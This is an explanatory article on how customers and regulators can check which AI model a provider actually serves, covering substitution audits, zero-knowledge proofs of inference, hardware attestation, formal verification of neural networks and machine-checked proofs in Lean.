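Repeating a test reduces false alarms only if they come from chance. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows that many do not. It studies coding agents, whose providers may legitimately add instructions, change the sampling settings or switch the model's reasoning mode on or off. Such a change alters the replies every time, so a test that compares them with one fixed reference detects a real difference but wrongly reports a different model.

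Lu and colleagues served one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate set-ups and tried six existing tests. Each test wrongly rejected the service in at least one set-up. Model Equality Testing rejected it in every audit with reasoning switched off, and KBF did so in 67.5% of audits of one reasoning set-up. KBF had no false rejections in its own trials because they compared each service with itself, so they could not reveal errors caused by differences between set-ups.

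The researchers' own measurements did no better against a single reference, leading to false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits of this model. Across six cases with open-weight models, the average false-alarm rate for one group of measurements rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the audits were made four times as long to collect more data.

In the example of 1,000 services, suppose that 190 of the 950 honest ones have added instructions that always make them fail.

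| | Fail one test | Fail two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 services that substituted a model | 39 | 30 |
| 760 honest services with standard settings | 38 | 2 |
| 190 honest services with added instructions | 190 | 190 |

After two tests, the auditor would accuse 222 services, of which 192 are honest.

Tolerating larger differences does not solve this, because some honest changes altered the agent's behaviour more than swapping in a modified version of the model did. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance wide enough to clear every honest set-up, the test caught only 26.3% of substitutions. They instead list all the permitted set-ups in advance and collect reference replies from each. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if no single set-up explains all the evidence. This cut false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method depends on a complete list, so a customer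 would need the provider to disclose which settings it uses.

### What audits of commercial services have found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of four Llama models sold by nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights published by Meta, the models' developer. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. Some versions differed from the official weights as much as a completely different model would. This does not prove that any company substituted another model. Perplexity's replies, for example, varied less than the reference replies, but different sampling settings could also cause that.

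A smaller audit in *DiFR* suggests that a provider's answers can differ from the expected model's for innocent reasons. In November 2025, *DiFR* sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older template for the text placed around the user's question.

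The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official services are expensive or unavailable. They identified 17 shadow APIs that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three of these services. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

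On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's official service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that poor scores alone do not identify the cause. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* says fingerprints can also miss deliberate cheating, because a provider can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

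A drop from 84% to 37% would matter to a clinic whatever caused it. A customer can avoid resellers by buying directly from the developer, but none of these audits checked whether developers of closed models served the promised model on their own services.

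## Can a provider prove that it ran the model correctly?

A provider can prove that it ran the promised model without sharing the weights or requiring the customer to run a statistical test on many replies. It can attach a zero-knowledge proof to a reply, which shows mathematically that the computation was correct and reveals nothing else. For large models, these proofs still take far longer to produce than the replies. The provider can also run the model on trusted hardware, a chip that signs a statement about the software it is running. This runs at close to normal speed, but the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

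### How a zero-knowledge proof works

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a procedure that most of these systems share. For the clinic, it would work as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short string, similar to a hash, that ties the provider to those weights without revealing them.
2. The provider rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with extra checks for operations that don't fit.
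3. The provider answers the clinic's question. It then uses the weights and the intermediate results to produce a proof that every step followed the rewritten calculation.
4. The clinic's software checks the proof against the question, the reply and the published commitment.

The commitment is a one-off cost. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, compute it once and reuse it for every customer.

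Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation, because the verifier tests random combinations of the results instead of each result. Freivalds' test, which the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, shows how this works for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each inner bracket is one row:

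A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[2, 0], [1, 3]]

C = [[4, 6], [10, 12]]

The verifier could recompute all four numbers in C. The last one, for example, is 3 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12. In Freivalds' test, the verifier instead picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. With r = (1, 2):

B × r = (2×1 + 0×2, 1×1 + 3×2) = (2, 7)

A × (B × r) = (1×2 + 2×7, 3×2 + 4×7) = (16, 34)

C × r = (4×1 + 6×2, 10×1 + 12×2) = (16, 34)

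The two results match. If the provider changes the 12 in C to 13, the last line becomes (16, 36), which does not match (16, 34), so the test catches the error.

With r = (1, 0), the test would have missed the error. B × r is (2, 1), and A × (B × r) is (4, 10). Multiplying the false C by r also gives (4, 10), because the zero in r cancels the second column, including the 13.

The verifier can make such misses extremely rare by picking the numbers in r from a very large range. If each number can take p different values, a false C passes at most one time in p. In zkGPT, p is a prime number with 77 digits. Freivalds' test also takes far fewer multiplications than computing the product in the ordinary way, about three million instead of a billion for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices.

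The provider must not know r before it commits to C, or it could put the error where r is zero. Many systems, including Wang's, prevent this by computing the random numbers from a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far, so changing C also changes r. The two sides don't need to exchange messages, so the provider can publish a single proof that anyone can check later.

Freivalds' test reveals the weights to the verifier, who needs B to run it. In zero-knowledge systems, the provider and the verifier use a related method to reduce a claim about a whole matrix to a claim about one random combination of its entries. The provider reveals the value of that combination and proves that it is consistent with the committed weights. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the value reveals nothing about the weights.

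### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but a model's weights are fractions. The provider therefore has to quantize the model, which here means storing each number as a whole number of small units. If the unit is a hundredth, 1.37 becomes 137 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 7,124 ten-thousandths, and the provider has to divide by 100 and round to get back to hundredths, which gives 71.

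Imitating division or rounding with only additions and multiplications can take thousands of steps. Qu and colleagues instead have the provider supply the answer and prove that it is right. For example, 7,124 divided by 100 rounds to 71 if 7,124 lies between 7,050 and 7,149. The provider can prove that it does by showing that 7,124 − 7,050 = 74 appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 99.

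One such lookup takes little computation, but a model rounds constantly. zkGPT merges neighbouring roundings, but the lookups still took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds it needed to prove one run of a small model.

Softmax is harder still. A language model uses it in every layer to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token. It turns a list of scores, z, into positive shares that add up to 1:

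share of token i = e^(z<sub>i</sub>) / (e^(z<sub>1</sub>) + e^(z<sub>2</sub>) + … + e^(z<sub>n</sub>))

Each share depends on every score in the list, so a lookup table would need a row for every possible list. For 32 scores of 16 bits each, the table would have 2<sup>512</sup> rows.

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) solve this by splitting each exponent into digits. Since e^(−3.47) equals e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07), three tables with ten rows each can replace one table with a thousand. To avoid the division, the provider also subtracts a constant from all the scores, chosen so that the exponentials already add up to 1. The verifier only needs to check that the sum is 1, not how the provider found the constant.

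Quantization has little effect on quality. In tests by Qu and colleagues, it raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 29.3 to 29.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. But the proof covers only the whole-number version of the model, and providers normally run the floating-point version. The two versions can produce different output when two tokens are nearly tied, so a provider that wants to prove its replies would have to serve the whole-number version to customers.

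### How long the proofs take

Qu and colleagues compared several systems on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The version they used has about 124 million weights, a tiny number by current standards.

| System | Hardware | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 16-core processor | 4,026 seconds | 12.1 seconds | 7.8 KB |
| zkLLM | Nvidia A100 GPU | 15.8 seconds | 0.54 seconds | 126 KB |
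| zkGPT | 16-core processor | 21.8 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 101 KB |

zkLLM was faster than zkGPT, but Qu and colleagues put the GPU's computing power at about 30 times that of the processor.

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof is smaller than 200 KB and takes the verifier one to three seconds to check. They say zkLLM covers the entire inference process, meaning the calculation of an output. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *DeepProve*, saying that zkLLM proves only certain parts of the calculation, such as softmax. They also describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token.

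DeepProve covers all the tokens of a reply. Its proof certifies that the finished text is what the model would have produced, which takes less computation than proving the whole process of writing it. Gailly and colleagues, several of whom work for Lagrange Labs, report about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. A 300-token reply from Gemma 3 would therefore take about three and a half minutes to prove. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

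Attestable has reported the fastest speeds for a large model. The Israeli start-up was founded in 2025 and raised $20 million in its first funding round, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. In August 2026, it published what it called alpha results for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights. It reported speeds on a single Nvidia H100 GPU of 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens a second for four shorter texts together. Checking a proof took between 157 and 648 milliseconds.

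Even the lower speed is 37 times DeepProve's for Gemma 3, and it was achieved with a larger model. But the evidence for it is incomplete. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a critical review by the IT company noze, points out that Attestable had not named its proof system, published the total time to produce a proof or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The system also handled only texts of up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model normally accepts.

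The conference abstract of *NANOZK* reports proofs in 43 seconds for models the size of GPT-2. But a longer version of the paper, *NanoZK* (2026), measured complete blocks, the repeated units that make up the model, only up to a width of 128. GPT-2's blocks have a width of 768, and the paper only projects GPU performance at that size.

In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that zero-knowledge proofs "remain thousands of times slower than vanilla inference", meaning inference without a proof. The figures for zkLLM, which they cite, fit this description, since an ordinary pass through a 13-billion-weight model takes a fraction of a second on a GPU. DeepProve's developers claim that it is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems, so the gap has probably narrowed for small models. For large models, only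 Attestable's results suggest a similar narrowing, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

### Proving only some replies

The provider doesn't have to prove every reply. Qu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could run undercover audits like those Guo and colleagues propose, and penalise a provider that fails to supply a proof.

Suppose that proving a reply takes 3,000 times as much computing as writing it. Proving one reply in 100,000 would then add only 3% to the provider's computing. A service that sends five million replies would need 50 proofs. If the provider had used a cheaper model for one reply in ten, the chance that all 50 replies selected for proof came from the promised model would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, about 0.5%.

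Random sampling can also make each check faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to all the intermediate results of a reply. The verifier then picks a few random paths through the network from the output to the input, and the provider reveals only the numbers along them. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The proofs are somewhat larger, and a single check gives less certainty than a full proof because a false number may lie off the chosen paths. Anchuri and colleagues consider the method suitable for services that face repeated audits and penalties for cheating.

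Another method uses two competing servers. If their answers differ, the verifier looks for the first step at which their calculations differ, halving the range with each question. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 questions. The verifier then redoes only that step to find out which server is wrong. If both servers return the same wrong answer, the verifier won't detect the error.

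Pal and colleagues propose a method for services that process encrypted questions. The customer hides three extra tokens at secret positions in the question, then compares the model's scores for them with scores that a trusted party computed in advance. The provider can't read the question, so it can't tell which tokens it must process honestly to pass the check. In their tests, honest runs differed from the precomputed scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a model altered by a single step of extra training differed by at least 471. One version of the method was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge system on Llama-2-7B, but the encryption still makes replies much slower than ordinary ones.

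None of these methods automatically covers the random choice of each token. At temperatures above zero, a dishonest provider could pick an unlikely token and claim it came up by chance. Pal and colleagues note that drawing a token takes so little computation that the provider could add a zero-knowledge proof of that step with little overhead.

### Proofs about training

A commitment ties a reply to a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show the clinic whether those weights are any good. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test a model while keeping its weights secret.

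1. The auditor decides how to score the model, for example by how well it predicts the next token or how often it refuses dangerous requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the test and proves that the committed model achieved the stated score.

Because the developer commits before it sees the questions, it can't adjust the model to suit them. If the provider later proves its replies against the same commitment, the clinic knows it is using the model the auditor tested.

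Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and cover the model's main operations, not a complete test.

Such a proof shows how well the finished model performs, but not how the developer trained it. A regulator may want to know what data or how much computation the developer used. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and currently relies on developers to report the figure.

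Proving every training step would answer these questions, but it is far too slow for large models. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports a proving time of about one minute per update for networks with 10 million weights. At that speed, a run of a million updates would take almost two years to prove, and large language models have thousands of times more weights.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proving a random sample of training steps instead. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the model's design and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that the results match the hashes.

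The hashes alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place. The auditor would install a device that records the traffic between the developer's computers, and the proof would have to match this traffic too. The developer would also have to make its training bit-for-bit repeatable, so that repeating a step gives the same hashes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge training at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. No one has built the full system. The group lists 13 unsolved problems but thinks a working prototype is possible within about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across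 several data centres. Many of the most capable models use the first two, so the design would need major extensions to cover their training.

### How Apple's devices check a server

Trusted hardware avoids the extra computation that a mathematical proof requires. A chip runs the model as usual and produces an attestation, a signed statement about what software it is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company uses attestation on the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

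1. Apple calculates a hash of each version of the server software and adds it to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without others being able to detect it.
2. When a server starts, its chip allows only software that Apple has signed to run. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, holds the server's secret keys and prevents anyone from copying them.
3. The server sends the user's device an attestation with the hashes of its software, along with a certificate showing that it is genuine Apple hardware.
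4. The device checks the certificate and looks for the hashes in the public log.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. If the software isn't in the log, the device refuses to send the request.

The user's device makes this check automatically before every request. Security researchers must judge whether the software in the log deserves trust. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes what the company has released for them, including a security guide, the source code of some components and a program that runs the server software on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $1 million to researchers who find serious flaws.

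Apple built the system mainly to protect privacy. It promises to use the data in a request only to produce the reply, to delete that data afterwards and to prevent even its own staff from seeing it. The same mechanism can support a claim that the model ran correctly, because it protects the model files on the server as well as the software.

Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when the related software updates come out, whichever is sooner. Until then, a device may accept software that no independent researcher has inspected. Apple can't later hide that it used the software, though, because the hash stays in the log.

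### Attestation on other companies' chips

Most providers don't use Apple's chips, but Nvidia has offered a similar protection for AI, called confidential computing, since its H100 GPU. The main processor keeps the serving software in a protected area that the server's owner can't read, and it exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. Both chips sign reports about their own state with keys that their makers installed. The customer's software can check these reports before it sends a question.

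Google uses attestation in its Private AI Compute service. According to noze, Google wrote in a November 2025 document that a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". Under that rule, Google checks its servers against its own list, whereas an Apple device checks Apple's servers against a list that outsiders can inspect. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server gets the keys it needs only if a chip has confirmed every stage of its start-up. Anthropic described the design as a sketch of early research.

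An attestation identifies the model only if it covers the weights. Serving software can load many different models, so a signed statement that covers only the software would still be true if the provider substituted a cheaper model. The software can instead hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the attestation. The clinic would then need to get the correct hash from a trustworthy source, such as the developer or an auditor who had tested the model.

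### Trusting the chip maker

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust that the chip works as its maker claims and that nobody has stolen the keys used to sign the attestations. Apple tries to make tampering harder by photographing each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. But Apple makes the chips, signs the software and writes the program on the user's device that checks both. A clinic that uses a model on an Nvidia GPU can at least rely on a company other than the model's provider for attestation.

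Wang points out that protected chips are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes. Physical attacks are another known weakness, and noze notes that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated ones.

The small number of chip makers is itself a problem for agreements between countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such an agreement can't depend on one company's supply chain. They estimate that developing special chips for verification and installing them in data centres would take six to ten years.

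A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the provider's chips, because a faulty or dishonest chip would produce a proof that fails the check. The verifier instead has to trust the mathematics behind the proof and the program that checks it. Outside experts don't know which proof system Attestable uses, so they can't tell whether a false proof could pass.

### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

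Zero-knowledge proofs and attestations establish only which computation ran. If a model wrongly answers "No" when asked whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, the provider could still attach a valid proof or attestation to that answer. Ruling out the error would take evidence about how the model behaves, such as a proof that it always warns about a listed pair of drugs.

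## Can anyone prove that a model will behave as required?

Researchers can prove that a small neural network obeys a precise rule on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. No one can yet do this for a large language model that answers free text. Researchers haven't agreed on what a proof would have to show for a rule such as "gives no harmful medical advice". It is often easier to prove that a single output is right, and in mathematics AI systems now supply such proofs.

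### A network small enough to verify by hand

Formal verification of a neural network needs the network's weights, a set of allowed inputs and a specification. The verifier, here a program, tries to prove that no input in the set breaks the specification. It may instead find an input that does, called a counterexample.

Take a network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which can each be any number from 0 to 1:

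output = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs would not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of every intermediate number:

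1. x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
2. x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> also lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1 too.
3. The output is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The output could reach 2 only if x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds don't rule this out because they are computed for each unit separately.

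Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection between the two ReLUs. If x<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as x<sub>2</sub>, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1. If x<sub>1</sub> is smaller, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

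A sharper bound can avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

output ≤ (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. The best current verifiers use bounds of this kind first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### Why larger networks are hard

Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed which of these every unit does, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to analyse. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so a verifier may have to check 2<sup>n</sup> cases for a network with n units. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases.

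Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which researchers have found no fast method in decades of trying.

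Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle in which the goal is to find true and false values that make a formula true. A researcher can build a network whose inputs stand for true (1) and false (0). Some of its units calculate whether the formula is true, and the rest reject inputs between 0 and 1. If the specification is that the formula never comes out true, any counterexample solves the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

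NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Katz and colleagues' program delayed splitting units into cases for as long as possible, which let it ignore many of them.

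### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how thirteen tools did on 3,373 main-track problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on five of the test sets show how much its success depends on the type of network and the property.

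| Network | Weights | What the tool had to prove | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The right kind of advice throughout a range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Drone controller | 275 | Conditions for stable flight | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The same label for everything in a region around a sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
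| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label after tiny changes to any or all pixels | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |

Some of the problems on the 2017 aircraft networks originally took days to settle, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

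A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but the winner still left more than a third of their problems unsettled. The organisers of that test set had removed the easiest images, which lowers the success rate. But they had also simplified the networks, which label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

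Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers, while the winner received one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can show that a "proved" answer is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter more as AI writes verifiers. Two researchers created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant. It received no penalties in the main track.

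Even a correct proof may not cover the network as it runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore satisfy a specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on a particular machine.

### Why the methods do not reach chatbots

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) identifies a basic obstacle to verifying language models, which is that text lacks the obvious neighbours an image has, such as the same picture with every pixel slightly brighter. Adding the single word "not" to a question reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning intact.

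A verifier cannot try every possible prompt, so it has to reason about many prompts at once. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), that is feasible only when a compact rule describes the set of inputs.

Access to the weights helps, but the bounds become looser with each attention layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one of the larger attempts, tested whether the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 would still predict the same next token if the numbers representing a prompt changed slightly. It certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. A smaller safety margin would have raised this to 54%, but the paper used the larger one to eliminate false certificates. These certificates are not proofs, because the paper relied on sampling to check that the margin was large enough. They also cover only the next token, and a chatbot's reply may have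 hundreds.

Researchers can make the task easier by verifying less. *Beyond Red-Teaming* certifies only the last stage of a guardrail, a classifier that screens a chatbot's messages. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to prove an upper limit on how often a model produces unsafe output, instead of proving that it never does. If that limit were one in a million, a service that sent five million replies could still expect up to five unsafe ones.

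*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic long-term forecast. It reports that the main verification methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that progress will make it possible to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights. Someone would still have to state each property before it could be verified.

### What counts as harmful advice?

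Suppose the clinic wants a proof that its chatbot never gives harmful medical advice. The proof would need a definition of "harmful" that a computer can apply to any question and reply. The clinic might start with its list of dangerous drug pairs and require the word "warning" in every reply to a question that names a listed pair. The reply "Ignore any warning about warfarin and ibuprofen" would pass. A question about Coumadin and Advil, brand names for the same drugs, would not trigger the rule.

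The clinic could add brand names and require the reply to advise against the combination, but a doctor may have good reason to prescribe a risky pair of drugs and monitor the patient closely. The clinic could also ban recommending any dangerous treatment, but a chatbot that refuses every question would comply, and a patient can be harmed by not getting an answer. These rules are precise enough to verify, but none of them means quite the same as "no harmful advice".

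The sentence classifier in the competition shows how far a formal version can be from the original concern. Its developers wanted to guard against harmful advice from medical chatbots and against chatbots that fail to admit they are not human. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected example sentences and made variants of each, with typing errors, changed words or a new phrasing.
2. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers.
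3. They drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained all the variants of a sentence.
4. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

A proof shows that the classifier recognises everything in the box, but not that a new rewording will fall inside the box or that the chatbot behind the classifier gives good advice. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no real sentence.

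### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove claims about an AI system's effects as well as its output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

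The drone controller in the competition has a similar structure. A second small network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, serves as the world model. The verifier proves that the controller keeps this simulated drone stable, so the proof applies to a real drone only if the network imitates its motion accurately enough.

For the clinic, the specification might be that the chatbot's advice causes serious bleeding in fewer than one patient in 100,000. The world model would then have to cover how drugs act in different patients and how clinicians respond to advice. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such models are out of reach. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with the rules, a verifier would lack accurate data about starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*,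 a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology, where scientists do not know what much of human RNA does.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this by arguing that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and can use cautious assumptions for the rest. This works well for a narrow task. An engineer can prove that an infusion pump never exceeds a dose limit without modelling the patient's cells. But if the world model has to include worst-case assumptions about everything unknown in medicine, almost any advice might cause harm under those assumptions, and the verifier could approve very little.

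Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so they consider the slow spread of formal methods in the past a poor guide to the future. That answers the objection that proofs take too much work, but better mathematics cannot supply missing measurements of a patient.

Another proposal is to replace the network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, also a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out what the network was doing and wrote it as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The talk calls this a toy example. The method worked partly because everyone agrees on what addition is. The proof applies only to the program, so it doesn't protect a user who keeps using the network.

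One speaker would outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs without them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that giving up generally capable AI in favor of this approach would be uncompetitive.

### Proving one answer instead of the whole model

The clinic could protect this patient without a proof about every reply the model could give. An ordinary program could check each question for listed drug pairs and attach a fixed warning to the reply. Programmers could verify those few lines of code, and the warning would appear whatever the model wrote. The program would miss any pair or drug name that isn't on the list.

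Mathematics allows a much stronger check of a single answer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter which model wrote it or whether that model would write it again. Checking the proof requires neither the model's weights nor a claim about all possible inputs, so it avoids the two hardest parts of verifying a model.

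Writing formal proofs used to be slow, specialised work. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it announced ten more results. According to a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then produced the formal versions.

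On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. It adds that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

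Lean catches mistakes like sign errors. For the results without a Lean proof, specialists have to find these mistakes by reading, and hundreds of manuscripts arrived at once.

Proofs about software work the same way. A proof checker confirms that the code meets its specification for every input. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed a proof of its C code in 2009. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to write proofs for seL4. Qin and colleagues' engine for repeatable AI replies also uses verified code. But most software has no formal specification to check against. Chip designers have used formal proofs for decades, but they still rely on random tests for large designs and use proofs for smaller parts.

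### Someone has to read the statement

A proof checker cannot tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose that a programmer wants to prove that an infusion pump never gives more than the permitted dose, and writes:

limit − given ≥ 0

If both numbers are ordinary integers, this is the right condition. But if the programmer declares them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces any negative result of a subtraction with 0. With a limit of 2 units and 3 units given, it calculates 2 − 3 = 0, so the condition holds. The same is true for every possible pump program, including one that gives a fatal overdose. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true. The programmer should have written "given ≤ limit".

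Formal versions of mathematical problems can be wrong in similar ways. They may include an extra assumption that makes the problem easy, or define a term more narrowly than mathematicians do. If the same model finds the proof and writes the formal statement, both may contain the same misreading of the problem.

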